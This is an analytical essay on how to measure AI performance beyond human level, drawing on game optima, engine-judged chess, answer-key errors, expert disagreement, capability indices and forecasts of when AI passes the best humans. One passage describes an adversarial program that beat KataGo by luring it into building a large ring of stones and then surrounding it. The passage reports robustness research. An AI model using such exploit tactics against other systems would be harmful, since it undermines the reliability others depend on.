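| OpenAI's release, October 2026 | OpenAI | 372 families of results from about 4,000 problems (roughly 9%) |
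| ProofAtlas top 500, October 2026 | Language models | 90 of 500 (18%) |

These rates do not form a trend, because both the models and the difficulty of the problems differ. The 9% is also approximate, since one family can contain solutions to several problems. The mathematicians who set the First Proof questions had already found the answers, so the questions were not strictly open. They test whether AI can match individual experts, though OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least a couple had been open for years before the mathematicians solved them.

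On 6 October, the day of OpenAI's release, ProofAtlas published a new edition of its list that marks only six entries as having a claimed solution under review. Because the list replaces solved problems with unsolved ones, it makes AI look unsuccessful, so checking the 18% requires the previous edition.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* has a separate list of open problems that avoids this difficulty. Each problem has a program that can check proposed answers. Epoch AI tests leading systems on the list around the time of their release, according to its *About FrontierMath*. The list favours problems whose answer is an object that a program can test, such as a particular matrix or curve. Success on it would be weaker evidence that a system could find a proof, such as one of the Riemann hypothesis.

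The Millennium list is the shortest in the table but the hardest to dismiss as selective, because mathematicians chose its seven problems more than two decades before AI could attempt them. People solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, in the first 26 years. In 2026 OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, and the Riemann proof followed within three months. At the earlier human rate, the chance of two or more solutions in one year would have been less than one in 1,000. That calculation assumes the human rate was constant, but Masullo's draft suggests people may have been closer to a second solution than their record showed.

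## Measuring performance above the human level

A computer could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis even if no mathematician understood every step. Few other tasks can be checked this way. Usually someone has to judge the answers, and a judge who is worse at the task than the performer will mark some good answers as mistakes. The best standard for measuring performance above the human level is a known optimum, followed by a machine stronger than the performer. Answers supplied by people are the weakest standard.

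### Tasks with a known optimum

Nobody settled whether Chinook was better at checkers than Tinsley, but its creators proved in *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Working backwards from finished games, they calculated the result of perfect play from all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. They then searched forwards from the start until every line of play needed for the proof reached one of those positions. The resulting program cannot lose with either colour.

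Checkers grandmasters had expected for decades that perfect play would end in a draw. The team compared the main lines of the proof with published human analysis and found only unimportant errors in the analysis, so checkers experts as a group had come close to perfect play.

With perfect play from both sides, every position is a win, a draw or a loss for the player to move. Once researchers know these results, they can measure how far a player is from perfect play by counting errors. A move is an error if it turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, and the error rate is the share of the player's moves that are errors. Game results give only a rough idea of this rate, because a mistake that Tinsley's opponents failed to exploit would not show up in his few losses.

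This measure has two weaknesses. Tournament games start from an opening chosen at random from roughly 300, and the proof had to solve only 19 of them, so it does not give the correct result for every tournament game. Counting errors also treats all safe moves as equally good, though a move that sets a difficult trap wins more games against people than one that leads to a dull draw.

For Rubik's cube, the optimum is the fewest moves that will solve a given position. Rokicki, Kociemba and colleagues (2010) proved in *God's Number is 20* that 20 moves are enough for any of the cube's 43 quintillion positions. Michael Reid had shown in 1995 that one position needs 20, so they only had to find a solution of 20 moves or fewer for each position, rather than the shortest one. A desktop computer could find such solutions about 10,000 times as fast as the shortest ones, but the whole calculation still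 took about 35 years of computer time, which Google donated.

Any Rubik's Cube position can be solved in 20 moves or fewer. The team estimated that about 94% of positions need 17 or 18 moves, and that the average is 17.7. A person's distance from the optimum is their number of moves minus the length of the shortest solution to the same scramble, which a good desktop computer in 2010 could find in about three seconds. Methods simple enough to memorise typically need more than 40 moves, at least 22 above the average optimum. The best competitors in fewest-moves contests, who get an hour per scramble, average roughly 20 to 22 moves, only two to four above the average optimum.

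The average number of moves over many Rubik's Cube scrambles is more informative than a record, because a very short solution may just reflect an easy scramble. About 3% of positions can be solved in 16 moves or fewer. Most cube contests reward speed rather than short solutions, and nobody knows the fastest possible time.

### Using a stronger machine as the judge

The optimum in chess is unknown for most positions, so researchers use strong programs as a substitute. In 2006 Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko had the engine Crafty analyse the moves that world champions played in title matches. An engine's evaluation of a position is roughly its estimate of one side's advantage, measured in pawns. For N moves, Guid and Bratko's main measure was

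average loss = (1/N) × Σ (value of the engine's best move − value of the move played).

José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, had the lowest average loss. He often played quiet positions, which offer fewer chances to go wrong, so Guid and Bratko also tried to adjust for how complicated each player's positions were.

Critics objected that Crafty, which searched only 12 half-moves ahead, was weaker than some of the champions it was used to rank. Guid and Bratko replied that a program can rank players correctly without being stronger than they are, and they found that the ranking changed little when Crafty searched to other depths.

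Their defence works if the engine's mistakes affect every player about equally. Suppose the true average losses of two champions are 0.10 and 0.12 pawns. An engine that adds 0.05 to both still ranks them correctly. But suppose the engine undervalues the long-term sacrifices that the better player favours, and so adds 0.08 to that player's loss and 0.05 to the other's. The measured losses are then 0.18 and 0.17, and the order reverses. Searching deeper with the same engine might not reveal the problem, because it could undervalue sacrifices at every depth. Repeating the analysis with a differently designed engine is a better test.

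Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, developed a method that converts the quality of chess moves into an Elo rating. He estimated how often players at each rating play a chess engine's first choice, its second choice and so on, given how much lower the engine scores each alternative. The method then finds the rating at which a given set of moves would be typical. This allows comparisons between players who never met, though the result still depends on the engine.

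A player who always chooses the engine's move gets the best possible score on these measures, because a move better than the engine's choice is scored as worse or, at best, equal. The KataGo scores for professional Go moves have the same limit. This limit hardly matters for judging people today, because the engines are so much stronger, but it means that an engine's own evaluations cannot show that another program is better than that engine.

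### What engine ratings measure

Ranking chess engines by their games against people would be slow. A grandmaster should score about one point in 100 games against an engine that is 800 Elo points stronger, and about 0.3 points against one that is 1,000 points stronger. If all the grandmaster's points came from draws, the chance of losing all 100 games would be about 14% against the first engine and 53% against the second, so 100 straight losses would barely distinguish the two gaps.

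Games between engines are much more informative about the engines than games against humans, but they cannot show how far engines are above humans, because adding 200 points to every rating on an engine list would not change any of its predictions. The rating differences between engines may also not hold against people. An engine that scores 64% against its previous version gains 100 points, but its results against grandmasters may not improve by the equivalent of 100 points.

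Elo ratings also assume that one number describes a player's strength against everybody. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to exploit KataGo's weaknesses. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at settings that are superhuman against ordinary opponents. The program gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring before KataGo defends it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the tactic and won 14 of 15 games in 2023 without a computer's help during play.

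One program beats the Go program KataGo but loses easily to amateurs, whom KataGo would normally beat. No set of ratings can represent all three results, because ratings rank players in a single order. A very high rating shows that a program does well against the opponents used to rate it, but someone who looks for a weakness may still find one.

### Errors in the answer key

On many AI tests, the yardstick is a list of answers that people wrote or agreed on. Suppose every question has two choices and 90% of the listed answers are right. A system that answers every question correctly will disagree with the key on the other 10% and score 90%. More generally, if a system is right with probability a, and its mistakes are unrelated to those in the key, its expected score is

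0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.8a.

The term 0.1(1 − a) is for questions where the system and the key make the same mistake, which the test counts as correct.

| System | True accuracy | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| As accurate as the key, with unrelated mistakes | 90% | 82% |
| More accurate than the key | 95% | 86% |
| Perfect | 100% | 90% |
| Copies the key, including its mistakes | 90% | 100% |

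If a test's answer key is wrong on 10% of the questions, a system that answers every question correctly scores 90%, while a system that copies the key, mistakes included, scores 100%. Any score above 90% therefore means the system repeats some of the key's mistakes. A system that scores 95%, for example, must share them on at least 5% of the questions. This is a real risk for models that learned from human answers, because they may have learned the same mistakes.

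### Certifying a model without the correct answers

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, show that a model can sometimes be proved more accurate than the average human labeller even when nobody knows the correct answers. They calculate the highest accuracy the average labeller could have and the lowest the model could have. The model is proved better if its lowest possible accuracy is above the labeller's highest.

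The limit for people comes from how often they agree. Suppose two people are each right with probability p, and that when one is right, the other is at least as likely to be right as usual. Both are then right at least p² of the time. Since they agree whenever both are right, p² cannot exceed their rate of agreement, so

p ≤ √(rate of agreement).

Two equally accurate people who agree on 81% of questions can therefore be right at most 90% of the time. For people of different accuracy, Xu and colleagues give a strict bound that averages agreement over all pairs, including each person paired with themselves. Because these self-pairs always agree, the bound is higher than necessary when there are few people, so they also use an approximation that leaves out the self-pairs.

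The lower limit on the model's accuracy is its agreement with the pooled human answer. This assumes that where the pooled answer is wrong, the model is more likely to be right than to give any particular wrong answer. The assumption holds for the perfect system in the earlier example, whose score of 90% is below its true accuracy of 100%, but not for the copying system.

Xu and colleagues applied the method to sentiment in film reviews and to SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

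| Task | Average person, upper bound (approximate / strict) | Best model, lower bound | Confidence that the model is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, two classes | 93.9% / 96.0% | 97.1% | 62% |
| Sentiment, five classes | 66.0% / 79.0% | 59.1% | None |
| SNLI | 87.9% / 90.4% | 91.9% | 99.99% |

The confidence is much higher for SNLI partly because it has 10,000 test questions, compared with 1,821 for two-class sentiment. The model's true accuracy on the five-class task could be well above the lower bound, so that result does not show that the model is worse than people.

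The confidence figures cover only sampling error, so they depend on the assumptions being true. Xu and colleagues tested the assumptions on 100 computer-generated images, asking online workers to name the most common colour or shape in each. The assumptions held, but the image models had an advantage because the correct answers followed from explicit rules. The SNLI models learned from people's labels, so they are more likely to repeat human mistakes. Xu and colleagues recommend obtaining a small set of reliably correct answers for each task to test the assumptions.

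Even if the assumptions hold, the method can show only that a model is better than the average labeller. Five labellers with an average accuracy of 90.4% could include one who is always right, if the other four averaged 88%.

### Cases on which experts disagree

Pooled answers are least reliable where experts disagree. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats an expert's answer as a biased coin toss. If 60% of experts favour the majority answer, another expert has a 60% chance of giving it. On 100 such questions, that expert has a 98% chance of scoring at least 50 but almost no chance of reaching 80. Someone guessing at random on two-choice questions would score 50 on average, so the test barely distinguishes the expert from a guesser.

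Elangovan and colleagues checked this with chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled for nine findings. Three other radiologists matched the majority label 95% of the time when all five had agreed, but only 63% when the vote was three to two. For detecting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, their F1 score fell from 0.98 to 0.72. The AI models scored about 0.76 whether or not the labellers agreed, so they were more than 0.2 behind the radiologists on the unanimous cases but about 0.04 ahead on the contested ones.

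An overall average can hide this pattern. Earlier studies of the same data reported expert-level performance because models scored 0.60 across five findings and radiologists scored 0.62. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement.

F1 scores are also low when a finding is rare. If 10% of images are positive and experts match the majority 90% of the time, their expected F1 is 0.64. If 1% are positive, it falls to 0.15. A low human F1 score, such as the radiologists' average of 0.387 in the comparison with CheXNet, may reflect rare findings and disagreement more than poor skill.

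Separating clear cases from contested ones is a good way to identify a weak model, but it does not help much in identifying one that is better than experts. Experts already score about 95% on the clear cases, and if a model detects something that all five radiologists missed, its answer is scored as wrong. On the contested cases, a model can outscore experts just by being better at predicting how they will vote.

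### When the model corrects the experts

Experts can sometimes recognise a better answer once they see it. Physicists supplied 50 unpublished research calculations for *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026). A world expert in the right specialty could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. To compare answers automatically, the researchers turned them into numbers that would be hard to guess.

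OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems with web access, at an average cost of $2.33 per problem, and 46 without it. The researchers first thought it had made several more mistakes, but when they consulted the physicists who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the human solutions. Every corrected solution matched Astra's. If there were three such errors, for example, Astra's first score with web access would have been 46, and three of its four apparent mistakes would have been the experts'.

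These corrections were possible because the experts could retrace a calculation and find the faulty step. However, this check would miss an error that Astra shared with an expert, because their answers would not have disagreed. Two independent calculations are unlikely to reach the same wrong number by chance, but both could rely on the same faulty formula from the literature.

No model solved the remaining problem, which asked for an equation that would produce a given curve. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that its solution involves some play on the wording. With so few failures left, the test can hardly measure further progress. Each system also had only one run, and a system that solves 91% of such problems would still have about a 5% chance of getting at least 49 out of 50.

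Chandra and colleagues conclude that the best systems match world experts at calculation, even in specialised fields, and may have passed them. They did not have other physicists attempt the problems, so there is no human score, though errors in the experts' own solutions suggest it would be below 100%. The test also starts after someone has chosen a question and turned it into a calculation. In the researchers' experience, AI is still worse than people at choosing interesting questions.

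### TASTE and the judgement of research ideas

Choosing between research ideas is harder to score, because nobody has a list of correct choices. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. Ten researchers rated AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. In each of the benchmark's 92 pairs, one researcher had rated the two proposals at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both ratings.

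Baig and colleagues estimated human performance by comparing these preferences with ratings by researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. The ratings agreed with the preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models did no better than chance. The human estimate is based on only 85 usable pairs, so it could easily be off by nine points. A more conventional comparison, limited to 50 pairs where another researcher had rated both proposals, gives 83%.

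The high human figure comes partly from selecting the clearest cases. Before discussion and selection, researchers agreed only 53% of the time, little better than a coin toss. A reader commenting on the *TASTE* announcement objected that the researchers had discussed their choices while the models had not. One of the benchmark's creators replied that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

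The 77% is not the highest possible score. If every pair has a better proposal, and two equally good researchers make independent mistakes, each is right with probability p, where

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.77.

This gives p = 0.87, so a perfect judge would agree with the labels about 87% of the time. A higher score would suggest that a model had learned the labellers' personal preferences. If the researchers share a mistaken belief, a perfect judge could agree with the labels much less often. A model with far better judgement than the researchers might then score below 77% and appear to be worse than them.

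In some pairs, neither proposal may be better. After analysing the discussions, Baig and colleagues attributed 17% of the disagreements to one researcher misreading a proposal, but 23% to different expectations about how techniques or future AI would behave, and 21% to different views of how much importance, feasibility and novelty should count. Experiments could settle many of the differences in expectations, but not how much novelty should count.

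### Manheim's argument and the replies

Manheim argues that this problem is general. People usually evaluate AI by comparing it with human judgements, which works well while the AI is worse than the judges. In 1970, grandmasters could have graded chess programs' moves and ranked the programs roughly correctly. By the late 1990s, grandmasters using the same method would have marked some of the best moves as mistakes.

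A test can also be too easy to distinguish good performance from much better performance. If people and AI both get full marks in a mathematics contest, the scores do not show which is better. Manheim gives self-driving cars as another example. Their accident rate can show that they are safer than human drivers, but as long as they obey the speed limit, it does not show whether they could drive safely at much higher speeds.

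The most direct reply is to use a test that does not depend on a human judge's ability. Manheim accepts that this works in mathematics, and proof checkers have since verified AI proofs of problems that no person had solved. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but people still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. A proof checker also can't measure whether a proof is illuminating or whether the theorem is worth proving.

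In medicine, later diagnoses can show that doctors' original readings were wrong. Suppose doctors find eight cancers in a set of scans, and an AI system finds the same eight and reports four more that no doctor can see. If the doctors' readings are treated as correct, a third of the AI's findings are false alarms. If three of those four patients develop a visible cancer within a year, only one of the AI's 12 findings was false, and the doctors missed three of 11 cancers. Manheim agrees that such outcomes would reveal the AI's advantage, but doubts that anyone would check.

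Treatment advice from an AI is harder to assess, because doctors will not follow advice they think is wrong, so nobody will find out whether it would have worked. A randomised trial could compare patients treated on the AI's advice with patients treated on their doctors'. But the trial would need doctors and an ethics committee willing to try the AI's advice, and they are least likely to agree when that advice departs furthest from accepted practice.

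Hugging Face's *Proof of Time* applies a similar approach to scientific ideas. Its benchmark gives models the evidence available at one date and asks them to forecast later citations, awards and changes in researchers' interests. The forecasts are scored against what later happened, so experts don't have to write an answer key. But a citation count is still a human judgement, made later and by more people, and it partly reflects fashion.

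Head-to-head contests don't need a judge more skilled than the contestants, as long as the rules decide who wins. They work for chess, but a debate needs an audience, which may prefer the more persuasive side to the one that is right. A scale that extends past the human level can also help. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* counts how many actions players need to complete the levels of interactive puzzles, and reports that Astra matched and surpassed human efficiency. When both sides can complete a level, the number of actions can still show which is more efficient.

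These replies cover much of the evidence people now cite for superhuman AI, but they are weakest for tasks like choosing research proposals. The human-written projects that the TASTE benchmark was modeled on were meant to last four months, with up to $15,000 of computing per month. Carrying out all 50 of the benchmark's proposals on that scale could cost $3 million in computing alone, and researchers would still have to judge which results were the most valuable.

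## Placing human levels on AI capability scales

To predict when AI will pass the best humans, forecasters need a score for the best humans on the same scale as the AI models' scores. They can then fit a line to the models' past scores and extend it to the date when it reaches the human score. They have hundreds of model scores to estimate the slope of the line, but often only one or two human scores to set the threshold.

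A single test makes a poor scale of AI capability. Weak models all score close to zero and strong ones close to 100%, so the test is useful for comparing models only during the months or years between those two stages. Forecasters therefore combine many tests.

### The scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates as new results arrive. The method assumes that each model has a single capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

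1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 12%. The slope is lower for benchmarks that mix easy and hard questions, because scores on them rise more gradually with capability.

A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce 1,324 scores. Two models can be compared even if they didn't take all the same tests. Suppose an old model took an easy test and a medium one, and a new model took the medium test and a hard one. Their scores on the medium test show how far apart the models are, which helps show how much harder the hard test is than the easy one.

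Like Elo ratings, these numbers have no natural zero, so Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 then has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The leading models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). The published index applies the same idea on a scale with larger numbers, where GPT-5 is at about 150. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the index had reached 161 by August 2026 and was rising by 15 points a year.

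The scale is least reliable at the top. When every model does badly on a new benchmark, the scores all lie on the flat part of the curve and barely show how hard the benchmark is. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks for this reason. The scale would then also overestimate the ability of any people who did well on those benchmarks.

### Human groups as test-takers

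A capability of 2.65 means little by itself, so the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added groups of people to the data as if they were AI models. The lab collected published human scores, sorted them into levels of expertise, and used the same calculation to estimate a capability for each group. It left out eight benchmarks that are easy for people but hard for AI.

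| Human group | Capability | Scores used | Date when AI reaches it on the trend line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Human | 0.55 | 34.5% on exam questions in many subjects (MMLU), 88.4% on school science (ScienceQA) | December 2022 |
| Skilled Generalist | 1.54 | 21.9% on GPQA Diamond, 40% on hard competition mathematics (MATH level 5), 72.4% on computer tasks (OSWorld), 96.8% on school mathematics (GSM8K) | February 2024 |
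| Domain Expert | 2.54 | 81.2% and 69.7% on GPQA Diamond, 89.8% on MMLU | May 2025 |
| Committee of Domain Experts | 2.97 | 35% on FrontierMath, 79.6% on professional finance tasks (PRBench Finance) | No date given |
| Top Performer | 4.53 | 90% on MATH level 5, 90% on a geography game (GeoBench) | October 2027 |

The levels are in the expected order, but some of the scores are weak evidence. The Skilled Generalists' 21.9% on GPQA Diamond is below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. The way questions were selected for that test lowers generalists' scores and inflates the experts' 81.2%, so the gap between the two levels is probably too wide. OpenAI recruited a separate group of experts, so their score of 69.7% is a better guide to expert performance.

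The committee level doesn't measure what committees can do. The 35% on FrontierMath is the best-of-eight score from Epoch AI's competition, and the 79.6% is how often finance experts agreed with one another, not how well they did the tasks.

### How far the forecast date could move

The top level matters most for judging when AI passes the best humans, and it depends on two scores. The mathematics score comes from one university student who had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The geography score comes from a top player of a game about working out where a picture was taken. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab gives Fields Medal mathematicians as an example of Top Performers, but neither score came from a Fields medalist.

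High scores also determine capability poorly. By the formula, on a benchmark with a slope of 1, a person who scores 90% is 2.2 units above its difficulty. Someone with 94% would be about half a unit higher, and someone with 85% about half a unit lower. A few lucky or careless answers could make that much difference. (On a benchmark with a steeper slope, the same change in score would move the estimate less.)

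The lab's projection takes the three best models available at each date and continues their progress in a straight line. Based on the crossing dates in the table, that line rises from 0.55 in December 2022 to 4.53 in October 2027, or about 0.82 units a year. This is consistent with the 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues found, because their original scale has larger units. GPT-5 is 1.87 units above ScienceQA on the original scale and 2.81 above it on the new one, so one original unit equals about 1.5 new ones.

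If the threshold moves by 0.5, the date moves by

0.5 / 0.82 = 0.61 years,

or a little over seven months. A threshold of 4.03 would put the crossing in about March 2027, and one of 5.03 in about May 2028. The lab's 95% confidence interval, from May 2027 to March 2028, extends only about five months either side of its estimate. As the lab states, the interval leaves out uncertainty about the threshold. An error of half a unit in the threshold would therefore be enough on its own to move the date outside the interval.

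The lab later revised these levels in *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), its follow-up from late August. The follow-up moves the olympiad medallist from Top Performer to Domain Expert. The Top Performer level keeps the geography score and now includes 94.4%, the best result by any human rater on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. The follow-up also moves the 89.8% on MMLU from Domain Experts to the best high-school students, because it was an estimate based on the top 5% of student test-takers.

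Projecting a date from a straight line also assumes that progress is steady. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on several measures around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. The speed-up was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can train models on the results. A line that includes the slower years could therefore give too late a date for programming and mathematics, and a line fitted only to the faster years could give too early a date for other subjects.

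### The forecast and AI results to date

The forecast date of October 2027 already looks too late for mathematics. The forecast described elite individual performance as out of reach for now and listed FrontierMath among the hardest tests. AI has since scored 87% on the levels of FrontierMath where eight human teams scored a combined 35%. It has also solved open problems that the whole field had failed to solve, in some cases with a mathematician's help. Even without an olympiad score, these results exceed what the lab's Top Performer did on a set of competition problems.

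The best models also outscore experts on tests of scientific knowledge. They exceed every expert score on GPQA Diamond. On WMDP, which tests knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction, the best model scores in the follow-up were 87.5% in biology and 80.9% in chemistry, while people with PhDs in those subjects scored 60.5% and 43.3%.

These leads are weaker evidence about scientific ability. Every model since 2023 scores above every human group on the follow-up's measure of scientific knowledge and reasoning. The models of 2023 were clearly not better scientists than people with PhDs, so the measure does not capture the ability to do research. The lab concludes that these tests mostly reward recall across a whole field, which puts a chemist who has specialised for years at a disadvantage.

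The follow-up estimated that in August 2026 the best models were only just reaching the Skilled Generalist level on longer practical tasks, such as fixing software or completing freelance projects. A single date for when AI passes the best humans therefore combines subjects in which it passed them some time ago with others in which it may still be behind.

### One scale or several

Under the formula, expected scores rise with capability on every benchmark, so a test-taker with higher capability than another should do better on all of them. Comparisons between people and AI models break this rule. Most people do almost perfectly on some visual puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while the reverse is true of many models, so no single ranking can reproduce both results.

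When the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab put the eight benchmarks that are easy for humans back into the calculation, the Average Human ranked above both the Skilled Generalist and the Domain Expert. This happened because the calculation treats a benchmark as difficult if AI models struggle with it. Ordinary people had mostly taken such tests and done well, while the experts had mostly taken science exams. The lab then added invented scores of 100% for generalists and experts on tests where average people scored above 90%. This moved most expert groups back above the Average Human, but the Average Human's level was still too high.

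Leaving out those benchmarks puts the human levels back in a sensible order, but it also removes many of the tests on which people do best against AI. The crossing dates therefore apply only to technical and scientific questions. A reader of the lab's post objected that average humans, generalists and experts all still have jobs. The lab replied that its levels describe accuracy on specific, closed-ended tests and don't imply that AI can replace the people who took them.

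Even the technical tests don't all fit one scale. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on GeoBench, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. One of the two Top Performer scores also comes from GeoBench, so the human threshold depends partly on a test where the scale predicts AI scores poorly.

*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single capability with four: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long, multi-step tasks), and performance on older question-answering tests. The weight of each ability varies by benchmark, and a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The four-ability model was much better than a single scale at predicting scores left out of the calculation.

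| Ability | Position of the best models in August 2026 | Forecast if the recent trend continues |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human group, with probabilities of 85% to 95% | Already passed |
| Agentic capabilities | About Skilled Generalist | Committee of Domain Experts by mid-2027 |
| Fluid intelligence | About Skilled Generalist | Domain Expert by spring 2027, Top Performer by mid-2028 |

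The lab made no forecast for the older question-answering tests, because nobody had run the tests that best define this ability on current models.

Estimating four abilities takes far more data than estimating one, and the average test-taker had only about six scores. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a result. To get a stable answer, the lab had to build in assumptions, such as that a Domain Expert is at least as good as a Skilled Generalist at everything. Even then, four of the ten runs of the calculation placed the human groups differently. In those four, the best models were still below the Average Human in fluid intelligence but close to passing every human group in agentic capabilities. Both versions fit the scores equally well, so the exact dates are not very reliable. The conclusion that AI is much further ahead in knowledge than in abstract puzzles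 is safer, because it holds in both versions.

### Percentiles and population scales

Another way to define human levels is by the share of people a system outperforms. Google DeepMind's 2023 *Levels of AGI* framework does this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across the whole range of mental tasks. A system is "Competent" if it reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th and "Virtuoso" at the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

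Percentiles are easy to understand, but they compress the differences among the best humans. On a normal curve, the 99th percentile is 2.3 standard deviations above the median, while the expected best of a million people is 4.9 above it. More than half the distance from the median to the expected best therefore lies within the top percentile.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a newer proposal from the company by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), divides thinking into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition. Researchers would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Each system's profile would show what percentage of the sample it outperforms on each faculty. A system above the median on nine faculties and below it on the tenth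 would have a significant weakness that an overall average could hide.

This design avoids comparing crowd workers on one test with professors on another, which causes many of the Epoch scale's problems. It is much less suitable for locating the best humans, because a sample of ordinary adults would include few top specialists in any field. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that no practical sample will capture the full range of human ability. They considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but note that the uncertainty in a maximum score is hard to quantify.

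Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, use levels that keep rising as success becomes rarer. If p is the share of the world's population that would answer a question correctly, the question's level is

−log_B(p),

where B is the factor by which success becomes rarer from one level to the next. With B at 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, one that one in 100 can answer is at level 2, and one that one in 100,000 can answer is at level 5. Romero and colleagues estimate B separately for each of 18 kinds of ability and knowledge, so that the same level means the same rarity in all of them.

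Nobody has tested a sample of the world population, so the researchers start from existing tests, such as the international school assessments PISA and TIMSS. They describe the people who took a test to a language model, tell it what share of them answered a question correctly, and ask it to estimate the share for the world population. If 60% of a group of pupils answered correctly and the model estimates that 25% of the world population would, the 25% estimate puts the question at level 0.6.

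To check the method, the researchers had language models predict the results of a full test sample from those of a subgroup, and the best versions made small errors. This check didn't test whether extrapolating from a test sample to the whole world is accurate. The top of the scale is especially uncertain, because school tests contain few questions that only one person in 100,000 could answer. Even if level 5 is placed correctly, about 80,000 people alive today would reach it, so it is well below the level of the best human. The scale is more useful for comparing abilities. Romero and colleagues find that current AI ranks higher against people in knowledge than in other abilities, in line with the four-ability model.

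### The human range as a unit of measurement

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of how AI will automate AI research, uses the distance between ordinary and top professionals as a unit. It defines artificial superintelligence as a system whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. On any scale with meaningful distances, the threshold is

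best + 2 × (best − median).

In chess, the threshold depends heavily on which players count as professionals. The highest human rating is 2882. If the median professional is rated 2500, the threshold is 2882 + 2 × 382, or 3646, which is about Stockfish's rating on its engine list. If the median is 2200, the threshold is 4246, far above Stockfish's rating. Any error in the estimate of the best human is also tripled, so if the best human is really 50 points stronger than the record suggests, the threshold rises by 150.

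The most important human gap in the model is in research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. In the August 2026 update, one of the three forecasters raised the estimated ratio between the top researcher's taste and the median researcher's from 3.7 to 4, after seeing early results from a test of research taste. If each further gap of the same size multiplies the value of a researcher's choices by the same factor, a superintelligent researcher, three such gaps above the median, would have 4³, or 64, times the median researcher's taste, compared with 51 times under the old ratio. Raising the ratio by about 8% therefore raises the threshold for superintelligence by about a quarter.

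The forecaster also raised the estimate of how fast AI's taste improves, which has the opposite effect. The AI Futures Project originally based that estimate on how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures.

### How long AI took to cross the human range

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has studied how long AI took to get from beginner to top human level at several tasks. Chess took the longest of these. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that it took about 49 years. The period starts in 1957 with a program rated at about 800, though the evidence for that rating is poor. It ends in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 and passed the highest human rating at the time, Kasparov's 2851. If the period ends with Deep Blue's victory in 1997 instead, it is 40 years.

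AI took more than 30 years to cross the range of human performance in Go, according to Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) gives about 38 years for checkers, and Korzekwa's *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) gives about 21 years for StarCraft, a strategy video game.

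| Task | AI reached beginner level | AI reached top human level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Checkers | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 21 |
| Image classification (ImageNet) | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Some end points are more demanding than others. In StarCraft, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional who seems to have ranked 13th in that year's world circuit, so it had reached a high professional level but had not necessarily passed the best player. For images, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) had no champions to compare with AI. It used five people who tried the task informally as its beginners, and their median score was 81% correct. Its top human was the better of two trained annotators, who had an error rate of 5.1%. A large contest for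 people might have produced a much better human score and a later end date.

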